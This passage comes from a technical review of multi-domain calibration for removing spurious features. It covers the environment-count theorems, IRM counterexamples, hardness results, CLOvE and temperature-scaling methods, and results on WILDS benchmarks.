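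$$w^\top\Sigma_e w - \mu_e^\top w = u^\top\mu_0 - u^\top\Sigma_0 u.$$

The right side involves only stable features, so it is the same number $c$ in every environment. Each environment thus adds one equation that $w$ and $c$ must satisfy. We can write that equation as a product of two vectors:

$$(\Sigma_e w - \mu_e,\ 1)\cdot(w,\ -c) = 0.$$

Suppose $w$ is not zero. Then the $k$ vectors on the left, one per environment, are all perpendicular to the same nonzero vector, so they cannot span all $d+1$ dimensions. But general position means that they do span them for every nonzero $w$. This is a contradiction, so $w = 0$.

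The condition adapts one that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced for IRM. Wald and colleagues show that it almost always holds once $k > 2d$, because for any fixed means, the covariance matrices that violate it have measure zero. The $2d$ threshold comes from this argument and is probably higher than necessary. The equations have only $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and $c$, so $d+2$ equations should normally rule out everything except $w = 0$.

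Wald and colleagues prove that fewer environments are enough when the noise is isotropic, meaning that the spurious features are independent given the label and share one variance $\sigma_e^2$ in each environment. The equation becomes $\sigma_e^2\|w\|^2 - \mu_e^\top w - c = 0$, which is linear if we treat $\|w\|^2$ as another unknown. This gives $d+2$ unknowns, so $d+2$ environments are enough if the vectors $(\mu_e, \sigma_e^2, 1)$ are linearly independent.

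Two assumptions matter most. The fixed base rate $\eta$ makes the first term of the log-odds equal in every environment; if it changed, even a classifier that used only stable features would be miscalibrated somewhere. The Gaussian assumption makes the log-odds a straight line in the score, so calibration reduces to one number per environment. With other distributions, the log-odds can be a curve, and calibration then requires whole curves to match. This stricter condition may rule out spurious features with fewer environments, as with the digits and colours, but each case would need its own proof.

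### An example where two environments are too few

Suppose the two values of the label $y$ are equally common. The data have one stable feature $x$, with mean $3y$ and variance 1 in every environment, and one spurious feature $z$. The spurious feature has mean $y$ and variance 1 in the first training environment, and mean $3y$ and variance 2 in the second.

The score $s = x + 2z$ has mean $3 + 2 = 5$ (times the label) and variance $1 + 4 = 5$ in the first environment, and mean $3 + 6 = 9$ and variance $1 + 8 = 9$ in the second. The ratio of mean to variance is 1 in both, so the true log-odds given $s$ are $2s$ in both. A classifier that reports log-odds of $2s$ is therefore perfectly calibrated in each training environment, even though two thirds of its weight is on the spurious feature $z$.

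Suppose $z$ has mean $-y$ and variance 1 in a third environment. The score has mean $3 - 2 = 1$ and variance 5, so the true log-odds are $0.4s$. At a score of 1, the classifier predicts a probability of 88%, but the true rate is 60%.

The usual safeguard, choosing the most accurate of the calibrated predictors, excludes this one, but another takes its place. The two training equations have the solutions $w = 0$ and $w = 2$. With $w = 0$, the stable weight is 3 (or 0, which gives the constant predictor). With $w = 2$, the constant $c$ is 2 and the stable weight must satisfy $3u - u^2 = 2$, so it is 1 or 2. The table shows each classifier's error rate.

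| Score $s$, reported log-odds $2s$ | Errors, first environment | Errors, second environment | Errors, third environment | True log-odds, third environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | 0.135% | 0.135% | 0.135% | $2s$ |
| $x + 2z$ | 1.27% | 0.135% | 32.7% | $0.4s$ |
| $2x + 2z$ | 0.234% | 0.027% | 7.9% | $s$ |

The score $2x + 2z$ has an average training error of 0.130%, slightly below the stable rule's 0.135%. Squared error and log loss give the same ranking. The most accurate predictor that is calibrated in both environments therefore uses the spurious feature, and its error in the third environment is almost 60 times that of the stable rule.

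Training on all three environments would solve the problem. The vectors $(1,1,1)$, $(3,2,1)$ and $(-1,1,1)$ are linearly independent, so by the $d+2$ count only the stable rule and the constant are calibrated in all three.

A third environment does not always help. With $w = 2$ and $c = 2$, the equation becomes $4\sigma_e^2 - 2\mu_e = 2$, or $\mu_e = 2\sigma_e^2 - 1$. Even a hundred hospitals would leave both bad scores perfectly calibrated if their means and variances all lay on this line. General position rules that out, but it doesn't rule out hospitals that lie very close to the line. If $z$ has mean $2.9y$ and variance 2 in the third training environment, the theorem applies and $x + 2z$ is miscalibrated. But its true log-odds there are about $1.96s$ instead of $2s$, a difference that would take an enormous amount of data to detect.

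### Regression with causal features

The second theorem of Wald and colleagues adds causal features, such as smoking, whose distribution may differ between environments. The label is now a number equal to a fixed linear function of the causal features plus noise of fixed variance. The spurious features equal the label times a vector that depends on the environment, plus noise. The model predicts a constant variance and a mean that is linear in all the features.

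Under Gaussian assumptions, the average label at a given prediction is a linear function of that prediction. Calibration requires its slope and intercept to agree across environments, which gives one set of equations per environment. If the environments vary enough, and the average label differs between at least two of them, the only calibrated predictor is the true linear function of the causal features.

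This conclusion is stronger than Theorem 1, which rules out spurious features but still allows a constant predictor or one that uses only some of the stable features. Here a constant predictor cannot be calibrated in every environment because the average label differs between environments.

The number of environments needed depends on what has to be calibrated. With $d_c$ causal and $d$ spurious features, removing the spurious features requires more than $d_c + d + 1$ environments if only the mean must be calibrated. If the variance around the prediction must agree as well, more than the larger of $d_c + 2$ and $d$ is enough. For 10 causal and 100 spurious features, 101 environments are enough with the variance condition, compared with 112 without it.

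### Can fewer environments be enough?

These are large numbers of environments. The 17 hospitals in the ovarian tumour study of Barreñada and colleagues would satisfy Theorem 1 for at most eight spurious features, and an image can contain thousands. It therefore matters whether removing spurious features really takes this many environments or only the method of proof requires them.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that much of the limit is real. They analyse IRM in the isotropic version of the same model, with unlimited data, and construct a solution that relies on spurious features whenever there are at most $d$ training environments with linearly independent means. Because there are $d$ unknown weights and at most $d$ equations, there is a direction $p$ in which the mean of the spurious features, divided by their variance, is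 the same in every training environment. The combination $p^\top z$ then has the same relation to the label in all of them, although it consists entirely of spurious features.

A classifier can add this combination to the stable features, and the best weights are the same in every training environment. Its output is the true label rate given the features it uses, so it is calibrated in each environment and feasible under IRM. It also uses strictly more information about the label than the stable features provide, so its training loss is lower. With $d$ or fewer environments, neither IRM nor calibration combined with accuracy therefore reliably finds the stable predictor.

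Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a feasible predictor can use only spurious features and still have lower error than the best stable predictor in every training environment where the spurious signal is strong enough. In their small numerical examples, such a predictor remained possible until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of stable ones.

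They prove that IRM discards the spurious features when there are more than $d$ environments, under conditions they describe as mild. Wald and colleagues note that calibration in the isotropic model needs one more environment, $d+2$ instead of $d+1$, and attribute the difference to IRM's minimization of the loss, which removes one more degree of freedom. The example above casts some doubt on this advantage. It has one spurious feature and two environments, which should be enough for IRM. But IRM can use the single number $2x + 2z$ as its representation, because the best coefficient on that number is the same in both environments, and this solution has a lower training loss than the stable rule. The example must therefore violate the theorem's conditions, but it is not a rare coincidence, since a similar solution still exists after small changes to the means and variances. It seems safer to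 plan on $d+2$ environments for both methods.

The limit also holds under more complicated noise. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) let the spurious covariances vary almost arbitrarily between environments, with some random noise added. They prove that with at most $d$ environments, some purely spurious score $w$ satisfies $w^\top\Sigma_e w = w^\top\mu_e$ in every environment. This is the calibration equation from the proof of Theorem 1, with no stable features and $c = 0$.

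But the same paper gives a method that needs only on the order of $\log d$ environments. The method looks for features whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, which is a stronger requirement than a stable label rate.

1. Divide the training environments into small groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of feature combinations whose means and covariances, given the label, match across the environments. Discard the rest.
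3. Repeat with the next group, starting from the combinations that are left.

A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions. The linear count thus results from testing only the label rate at each score. However, if smoking rates differ between hospitals, the distribution of smoking given the label usually differs too, so the stronger matching test would discard a causal feature that calibration allows a model to keep.

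Some evidence also suggests that the worst case is not typical. Arjovsky and colleagues call their count of the environments IRM needs in the linear case pessimistic, because two were often enough in their experiments. In one set of simulations with ten causal features, ten non-causal features and only three training environments, IRMv1 usually recovered the true weights far more accurately than ordinary training did. Those environments differed only in one number, the scale of the noise, so they could vary much less than the theorems allow.

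### Predictors that are not linear

Theorem 1 has no counterpart for general neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues report that they tried and failed to formulate a nonlinear version of general position for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on nearly all the training data and badly elsewhere, which gives a reason to doubt that a useful nonlinear version exists.

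The construction uses a ball around the mean of each training environment in the space of spurious features (two balls if the two labels are counted separately), large enough to contain almost all of that environment's cases. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the stable features, while outside them it uses all features, exactly as ERM would. In high dimensions, an environment's cases concentrate at a predictable distance from its mean, so very few fall outside.

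With 100 spurious features of variance 1, for example, a case is typically about 10 units from its mean, and balls of radius 14 miss fewer than 4 training cases in a million. Suppose there are five training environments, and a new environment's mean is at least 44 units from every ball's centre. The theorem's bound then implies that the predictor agrees with ERM on more than 99.9% of the new cases. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on about 97% of the new cases.

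The theorem is about IRM's penalty, which is tiny for this predictor, but the predictor's calibration error is also tiny. The stable predictor is calibrated in every training environment, and changing its output on a fraction of the cases can raise the expected calibration error by at most twice that fraction. Here this bound is less than 0.00001 in each environment. Requiring exact calibration might still exclude the predictor, but the number of samples needed to tell it apart from the stable one grows exponentially with $d$.

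Adding environments helps only if they nearly cover the regions where the model will be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training could then be expected to do about as well. The linear theorems avoid this problem because a linear score applies the same rule near the training data and far from it.

### Finite data

With finite data, how much the environments differ can matter more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear-Gaussian regression in which the task is to recover the stable directions themselves, which is a different goal from calibration. They measure diversity by $\gamma$, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature, given the stable ones. With $r$ stable and $d$ spurious directions, $k$ environments and $n$ samples in each, the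 critical sample size is

$$n^* \propto \frac{r\,d}{k\,\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than $n^*/2$ samples per environment, every method has a large error on some instance of the problem, while with more than $2n^*$, some method's error shrinks as data accumulate. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, which requires at least $d+1$ environments, close to the number that IRM and calibration need. If the spurious features depend on the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough.

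Doubling the diversity reduces the data needed as much as quadrupling the number of environments does. In simulations with 20 features, of which four were stable, Zhou and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6, and the share of stable features among the four selected rose from 20%, no better than guessing, to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised that share from 70% to 100%. The simulations used four environments, while the full condition requires 17. The method only had to pick individual features from a list, which is easier than excluding every possible combination of them.

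Even with unlimited data, finding the right set of variables may take too long to compute. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) considers two environments whose covariances are known exactly. It proves that deciding whether some set of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both is NP-hard, even when the environments differ enough to identify the right set. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Trying every set is impractical for all but small problems, since 30 variables already have more than a billion subsets.

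Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for finite samples, but they assume without proof that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. Both hardness results concern the worst case. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions that make the problem easy. One is that each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments while each stable feature's does not.

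Large models pose a further difficulty because they can fit their training data perfectly. Wald, Yona and colleagues examine linear classifiers with far more features than training examples in *Malign Overfitting* (2022). Their two environments have the same noise, and the spurious signal lies along a single direction with a different strength in each. With unlimited data, calibration in both environments would be enough to remove the spurious feature. Because a score has the same variance in both environments, calibration forces its means to be equal too, which is possible only if the score ignores the spurious direction.

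With finite data, however, they prove that for suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, any learning rule whose classifier separates the training data by a fixed margin, however small, almost certainly has an error of at least 50% in the worst environment. A classifier that separates the data and ignores the spurious direction exists, but it cannot be identified from the data. Calibration on the training set does not help, because a classifier that is confident and right about every training case looks calibrated in every training environment.

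In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 and four other methods improved on ERM when there were few features. As the number of features grew, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage.

The remedy in *Malign Overfitting* is to impose the invariance condition on data that the model has not yet fitted. The algorithm trains one classifier in each of two environments on half of the data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine them, subject to the condition. The second step learns only two numbers, so the model can no longer fit every case. The condition used in the proof is that positive cases have the same average score in each environment, rather than calibration. Under this condition, the worst-case error can be made as small as desired in the same setting where every classifier that separates the data fails.

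## How can a model be trained or adjusted to be calibrated in every environment?

The theorems assume exact calibration, which no trained network reaches. Training therefore requires a measure of how far a model is from calibration in each environment. This measure must change smoothly with the model's outputs because training follows its gradient. ECE is unsuitable because it jumps. Wald and colleagues instead build on the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018) introduced for a single environment in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*.

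### The worst calibration test

Calibration requires $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)\,h(f)]$ to be zero for every test function $h$, and IRMv1 checks only one of them. MMCE is the largest value of this expectation over test functions whose size is limited by a kernel. The limit is needed because doubling $h$ doubles the expectation.

A kernel $k(r, r')$ measures how similar two outputs are. Wald and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel $k(r,r') = \exp(-2.5\,(r-r')^2)$. It equals 1 for identical outputs, 0.98 for outputs 0.1 apart and 0.54 for outputs 0.5 apart. Each kernel comes with a space $\mathcal{H}$ of functions, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, made up of weighted sums of the curves $k(r,\cdot)$ and their limits. In this space, every output $r$ has a vector $\phi(r)$ such that $\langle \phi(r), \phi(r')\rangle = k(r,r')$ and $\langle h, \phi(r)\rangle = h(r)$. If $h$ may have length at most 1,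 the worst test is

$$\mathrm{MMCE} = \sup_{\|h\|\le 1} \mathbb{E}[(Y-f)\,h(f)] = \sup_{\|h\|\le 1} \bigl\langle h,\ \mathbb{E}[(Y-f)\,\phi(f)]\bigr\rangle = \bigl\|\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)\,\phi(f)]\bigr\|.$$

The last step holds because an inner product with a vector of limited length is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. This gives the worst $h$ without a search. Up to scaling, it is $h(t) = \mathbb{E}[(Y-f)\,k(f,t)]$, the calibration error smoothed over neighbouring outputs.

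Squaring the norm gives an average over pairs of cases. For a sample of $m$ cases, it is

$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2 \approx \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i - f_i)(y_j - f_j)\,k(f_i, f_j).$$

A pair raises the penalty if both errors have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The effect is stronger the closer the two outputs are.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if the kernel is universal, MMCE is zero only under perfect calibration. A kernel is universal if functions in $\mathcal{H}$ can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, and the Gaussian kernel is one example. If a predictor is miscalibrated around some output, it fails the test given by a function with a narrow peak at that output, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains a function close to that one.

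For kernels with $k(r,r)=1$, they also show that MMCE is never larger than ECE. It can be much smaller. In Gopalan and Hu's example of two inputs with opposite labels, the outputs 0.49 and 0.51 give an ECE of 0.49 but an MMCE of only about 0.01, which seems more sensible.

### One penalty per environment

Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE) is the sum of the squared MMCEs of the training environments. Wald and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss $\ell^e$ with a weight $\lambda$:

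$$\min_f\ \sum_{e} \ell^e(f) + \lambda \sum_{e} \mathrm{MMCE}_e^2(f).$$

In the example with two hospitals of 1,000 patients each, every output is 0.9, so the kernel is 1 for every pair and the penalty is the square of the average error. That is $(0.85-0.9)^2 = 0.0025$ in the first hospital and $(0.95-0.9)^2 = 0.0025$ in the second, so CLOvE, the sum of the two, is 0.005. On the pooled data, the average error is zero, so the penalty is also zero.

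The difference comes from pairs with one patient from each hospital, which make up half of all pairs when the data are pooled. The two patients' errors have opposite signs on average, so these pairs exactly cancel the contribution of the others. CLOvE avoids this by only pairing patients from the same hospital. An ordinary loss cannot distinguish the two groupings because it is a sum over single patients.

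Squaring makes the penalties small, so $\lambda$ may have to be large. In Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, the predictor that uses colour but has no IRMv1 penalty has a CLOvE penalty of about 0.0007 with the Gaussian kernel above. With labels coded as 0 and 1, its squared error summed over the two training environments is about 0.021 lower than the digit rule's. The CLOvE objective is therefore lower for the digit rule than for this predictor only if $\lambda$ is above about 31. Even then, the best solution is not exactly the digit rule, because a squared penalty is flat around zero and using colour very slightly adds almost nothing to it. Kumar and colleagues add MMCE without squaring it, which penalizes small calibration errors more heavily.

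### Training with CLOvE

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases, so an environment with 25,000 images has 625 million pairs, too many to evaluate at every training step. On Colored MNIST, Wald and colleagues therefore draw a batch of 512 images from each training environment at each step. Kumar and colleagues found that batches of about 100 were large enough in a single environment, and report that the penalty increased running time by at most 10%.

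Small batches are noisy. Among 64 patients with a true risk of 90%, the share who are ill varies by about 4 percentage points by chance. A gap of 5 points is therefore hard to see in a single batch, and training has to average over many. The formula also pairs each case with itself. For a perfectly calibrated output of 0.9, this adds 0.09/64, or 0.0014, to the penalty on average, more than half of what each hospital contributed above. The added terms equal the ordinary squared error divided by the batch size, so they should do no harm in training, but anyone comparing penalties across batches of different sizes should leave them out.

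Kumar and colleagues got better results with a reweighted version, in which all the correct predictions together count as much as all the incorrect ones, because networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on new data. That version is no longer zero at perfect calibration. If a model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, its reweighted penalty is $(0.1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.64$, and the gradient pulls its confidence down towards 50%. Wald and colleagues use the unweighted version, the version the proof covers.

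Wald and colleagues also apply CLOvE to WILDS, a benchmark of data sets with real differences between environments, but there they use the penalty to train only a small new network with three hidden layers, in batches of 64. Its input is the values from the last hidden layer (or layers, for text) of a network that has already been trained. For Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node images from five hospitals, the original network trains on 335,996 images from four hospitals. The new network trains on another 60,000 images from those hospitals (15,000 from each), and the fifth hospital's images are used for testing. The standard WILDS split uses three hospitals for training and a fourth for validation, but Wald and colleagues changed it because the penalty needs held-out data from several environments.

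Held-out data matter because the penalty can already be zero on training cases that the network has memorized. Training only the top layers takes little compute and can teach the network to ignore a spurious feature it has learned, but it can't recover a stable feature that the network never learned.

### Confidence calibration and full calibration

The formulas above use the label $Y$ and the output $f$. Kumar and colleagues wrote theirs for problems with many classes, and instead used the confidence (the probability given to the predicted class) and the correctness (1 if that class is right and 0 otherwise). Wald and colleagues keep these quantities for two classes, where the confidence is the larger of $f$ and $1-f$. Their penalty therefore measures whether, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This property, called confidence calibration, is weaker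 than the one in the theorems.

Suppose a model outputs 0.8 for half of a hospital's patients and 0.2 for the other half, and the true rates of illness are 0.9 and 0.3. The model is 80% confident in its prediction for every patient. Its "ill" predictions are right 90% of the time and its "healthy" predictions 70% of the time, so its average accuracy is also 80%. The penalty is therefore zero, although both outputs are wrong by 10 percentage points.

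Suppose the true rates in a second hospital are 0.7 and 0.1. The predictions are then right 70% and 90% of the time, so this hospital has no penalty either, and CLOvE is zero overall. But patients with output 0.8 are ill 90% of the time in one hospital and 70% in the other, which is the kind of instability that multi-domain calibration is supposed to exclude. Wald and colleagues state in a corollary that CLOvE is zero if and only if $f$ is perfectly calibrated in every training environment. As the penalty is written, the corollary holds for the confidence but not for $f$.

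The gap does not affect their analysis of the two-feature example, because swapping the two labels and reversing both features leaves that example unchanged. The error at an output of 0.2 therefore mirrors the error at 0.8, and the two forms of calibration coincide. Real hospitals lack this symmetry. In the example above, 60% of patients are ill in one hospital and 40% in the other.

Because MMCE uses the confidence, it can also jump when the outputs change only slightly, which is the kind of problem that made ECE unsuitable. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the outputs are 0.49 and 0.51. Both predictions are always right but have only 51% confidence, so MMCE is 0.49. If both outputs move to exactly 0.5, MMCE drops to zero. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of class is not differentiable, and let the gradient pass only through the confidence.

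With two classes, using $y_i$ and $f(x_i)$ in the sum over pairs, as in the formula above, fixes the problem. The published formula for correctness also contains the confidence where it needs $f(x_i)$, so, taken literally, it treats every case with label 1 as correct and every case with label 0 as wrong. With more classes, the penalty has to compare whole lists of probabilities. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) argue in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* that calibrating only the most confident prediction is often not enough. They generalize MMCE with matrix-valued kernels and give unbiased estimators for the resulting measures. This is relevant to CLOvE because FMoW, one of the WILDS data sets that Wald and colleagues use, has 62 classes of land use.

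### The ordinary loss has to supply accuracy

Wald and colleagues call CLOvE a proper scoring rule, and Kumar and colleagues say the same of MMCE, but the term can mislead. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report scores as well. Unlike log loss and squared error, CLOvE is not strictly proper, because in the two-feature example a constant output of 0.5 receives no penalty, and neither does the digit rule.

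The squared error combines miscalibration with a lack of sharpness. CLOvE adds weight only to miscalibration, so increasing $\lambda$ never rewards sharpness. A very large $\lambda$ could hinder training when the illness rate is similar in every environment, because a network that has learned little can remove nearly all of the penalty by predicting that rate for every patient. Only the ordinary loss then pushes it away from this solution. Fine-tuning a network that already separates the classes probably reduces this risk.

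### Penalties that could replace MMCE

*Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) offers another way to train a model to be calibrated. If a model's forecasts are calibrated, labels drawn at random from the forecasts should follow the same distribution as the real labels, given the forecast. The paper's penalty uses a kernel to measure the distance between the two distributions. Estimates of this distance are differentiable, so a network can minimize them together with its usual loss.

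For two classes and a suitable kernel, the comparison reduces to the sum over pairs that uses $y_i$ and $f(x_i)$, which avoids the confidence problem. The method also covers regression, where CLOvE does not apply. Wald and colleagues therefore had to leave CLOvE out of their experiment on PovertyMap, in which a model predicts a wealth index from satellite images of African countries. Summing the new penalty over environments would be a small change to the training objective.

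Other recent work is less directly useful here. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) introduces the conditional kernel calibration error, again a kernel distance between distributions, as a way to compare models. *Towards Unbiased Calibration Using Meta Regularization* counts MMCE among the representative methods for training on a calibration measure and mentions focal loss as an alternative to the standard log loss. Focal loss gives less weight to cases that the model already predicts confidently and correctly. It may improve calibration within one environment, but it is a sum over single cases, so it can't tell whether errors in one hospital cancel those in another. (The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm takes a different approach, which belongs with the discussion of overlapping groups.)

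### Isotonic regression on a finished model

Wald and colleagues also propose two adjustments that change a trained model's outputs but not the model itself. Both use isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function $z$ and replaces each output $f$ with $z(f)$. The usual method picks the $z$ with the lowest squared error on held-out data, and they call it "naive calibration" when the data are pooled from all the environments.

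The pooled fit has the familiar weakness that errors in different environments can cancel. "Robust calibration" instead minimizes the squared error in whichever environment has the highest:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i}) - y_{e,i}\bigr)^2,$$

where $N_e$ is the number of held-out cases from environment $e$. This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it.

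The aim is to limit the worst miscalibration in any environment, but the worst squared error is a poor measure of it. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for every patient in the two hospitals, and $z$ changes this to $v$. The squared error is then $0.1275 + (v - 0.85)^2$ in the first hospital and $0.0475 + (v-0.95)^2$ in the second. The constants reflect how uncertain the illness is in each hospital, and $z$ can't change them. The first hospital's error is higher for every $v$ near these values, so the robust solution is $v = 0.85$. This calibrates the first hospital perfectly but leaves a gap of 10 percentage points in the second, while naive calibration would have left a gap of 5 in each. One way to fix this would be to subtract from each hospital's error the lowest error it could reach with its own $z$. The problem would still be convex, and the solution here would be $v = 0.9$.

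Neither naive nor robust calibration can repair ERM's predictor in the two-feature example. Naive calibration leaves it unchanged. Robust calibration sets its probabilities to the true rates in the environment where colour is 80% reliable, which raises its ECE in the other environment from about 0.04 to 0.08, and the predictor still chooses the label that the colour indicates.

With two classes, isotonic regression can change decisions only by moving the cut-off, for example when it raises outputs of 0.4 to 0.55, or by making different outputs equal. The accuracy gains on the two-class WILDS data sets, covered in the next section, must come from such changes.

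### A temperature for each input

In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) aim to make confidence reliable in new environments, not to improve accuracy. They start from temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides a network's raw scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but the predicted class stays the same.

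When one temperature is used for all environments, the calibration error is often lower on the pooled data than within individual environments. ImageNet-C consists of photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur or snow, at five levels of severity, which makes 76 environments counting the uncorrupted photographs. Yu and colleagues fitted a single temperature to pooled data from 31 of them for ResNet-50, a standard image network. On new images from the same 31 environments, the ECE was 1.1% for the pool but averaged 5.8% across the individual environments.

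Their method works as follows.

1. Fit a separate temperature in each environment on held-out data.
2. Run the held-out images through the network, take the features from its next-to-last layer, and fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature of an image's environment from those features.
3. For a new image, predict a temperature from its features and divide the scores by it.

In the hospital example, a temperature of about 1.27 turns an output of 0.9 into 0.85, and one of about 0.75 turns it into 0.95. The method can therefore give calibrated outputs in both hospitals if the X-rays reveal which hospital they come from. It uses the differences between the hospitals, while CLOvE is meant to make the model ignore features whose meaning differs between them. A model adjusted by temperature may depend on spurious features as much as before. Yu and colleagues prove an error bound for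 new environments, which is useful mainly if the new inputs resemble a mixture of those used for calibration.

In *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) later tested the method on four other image collections. The table gives the average ECE, in percent, in unseen environments. The first three rows are from Yu and colleagues and the other four are from Choi and colleagues.

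| Images | Environments used for calibration | No adjustment | One temperature | Multi-domain temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 31 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| RxRx1 (cells under a microscope) | 4 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 30 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 3 | 9.83 | 9.06 | 9.50 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 3 | 16.93 | 14.00 | 13.08 |
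| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 3 | 10.47 | 9.79 | 10.30 |
| Digits-DG (digits) | 3 | 12.55 | 11.08 | 10.85 |

The gain is large on RxRx1 and modest on Yu and colleagues' other two collections. On RxRx1, ordinary isotonic regression reached 8.99%, better than a single temperature but worse than the multi-domain method. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the multi-domain method hardly differed from a single temperature and was slightly worse on two of the four collections. The number of environments cannot fully explain this difference, since RxRx1 had only four. Choi and colleagues calibrated on new images from the network's training environments, while Yu and colleagues calibrated on environments the network had not seen. A network is probably about equally overconfident in all its training environments, so the fitted temperatures would hardly differ and the regression would have little to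 learn from.

The ImageNet-C test in the table is also fairly easy, because the calibration data contained the mildest and most severe corruptions and the test data contained the levels in between. When Yu and colleagues held out the most severe level instead, their method still reduced ResNet-50's ECE from 11.45% to 5.89%. But it raised EfficientNet-B1's ECE from 6.37% to 8.31%, although a single shared temperature raised it further, to 10.45%.

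Calibration is useful even if accuracy stays the same, because a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. A hospital could therefore estimate without labels how often the model is right on its own patients. On the unseen RxRx1 environments, ResNet-50's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with the multi-domain method and by 13.7 with a single temperature.

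Choi and colleagues propose a different way to choose the temperature. They replace the style of one image, meaning the averages and spreads of its features in an early layer, with that of another, and also swap content between images of the same class. Then they fit one temperature that suits the labels and keeps the predictions similar after these swaps. This reduced the average ECE to 4.31% on PACS, 4.75% on Office-Home and 6.53% on Digits-DG, but changed it little on VLCS, where it was 12.90%. The method seems to work mainly by lowering confidence, which worsens calibration where the network was not overconfident. When photographs were the unseen environment in PACS, the ECE rose from 1.30% without adjustment to 8.59% with it.

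## Do models trained this way predict better in unseen environments?

Wald and colleagues compared original and adjusted models in 33 cases, and the adjusted model was more accurate on the test data in all but one, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. It is much less clear that calibration caused the gain. A different decision threshold accounts for part of the gain. The adjusted models also used labelled data that the original models apparently never trained on, and CLOvE gave no reliable gain in an independent test on one of the same tasks.

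### Results on four WILDS data sets

The experiments use four data sets from WILDS:

- Camelyon17: does an image of lymph node tissue contain a tumour? The test images come from an unseen hospital.
- FMoW: which of 62 types of land use does a satellite image show? The test images come from later years than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions.
- CivilComments: is an online comment toxic? The environments are comments that mention one of eight groups of people, such as women or Muslims.
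- PovertyMap: how wealthy is the area in a satellite image? The test images come from unseen African countries, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth.

Wald and colleagues used the default WILDS settings to train DenseNet-121 on Camelyon17 and FMoW, ResNet-18 on PovertyMap and the language model BERT on CivilComments. Their training methods were ERM, IRM and DeepCORAL, which penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features. For CivilComments they replaced DeepCORAL with GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss in the worst environment. They then applied naive calibration, robust calibration or fine-tuning with CLOvE to each trained network, and ran every combination with four random seeds. The table gives averages over the four runs, with standard deviations in brackets. All values are percentages except those for PovertyMap.

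| Data set | Base training | Original | Naive calibration | Robust calibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | ERM | 32.63 (1.6) | 33.09 (2.1) | 37.19 (3.5) | 44.16 (1.8) |
| FMoW | DeepCORAL | 31.73 (1.0) | 31.75 (1.0) | 33.86 (1.6) | 40.05 (0.9) |
| FMoW | IRM | 31.33 (1.2) | 31.81 (1.6) | 34.41 (1.5) | 42.24 (1.4) |
| Camelyon17 | ERM | 66.66 (14.4) | 71.23 (8.9) | 71.22 (8.6) | 75.75 (4.9) |
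| Camelyon17 | DeepCORAL | 72.44 (4.4) | 75.97 (5.4) | 76.80 (6.5) | 79.96 (3.9) |
| Camelyon17 | IRM | 70.87 (6.8) | 73.25 (6.6) | 73.40 (6.9) | 73.95 (6.1) |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.65 (2.6) | 76.98 (0.5) | 78.99 (0.8) | 80.39 (0.7) |
| CivilComments | IRM | 40.61 (16) | 68.97 (1.3) | 68.92 (1.3) | 68.45 (2.0) |
| CivilComments | GroupDRO | 71.67 (0.7) | 76.20 (1.3) | 78.54 (0.8) | 80.07 (0.3) |
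| PovertyMap | ERM | 0.832 (0.011) | 0.827 (0.014) | 0.834 (0.006) | – |
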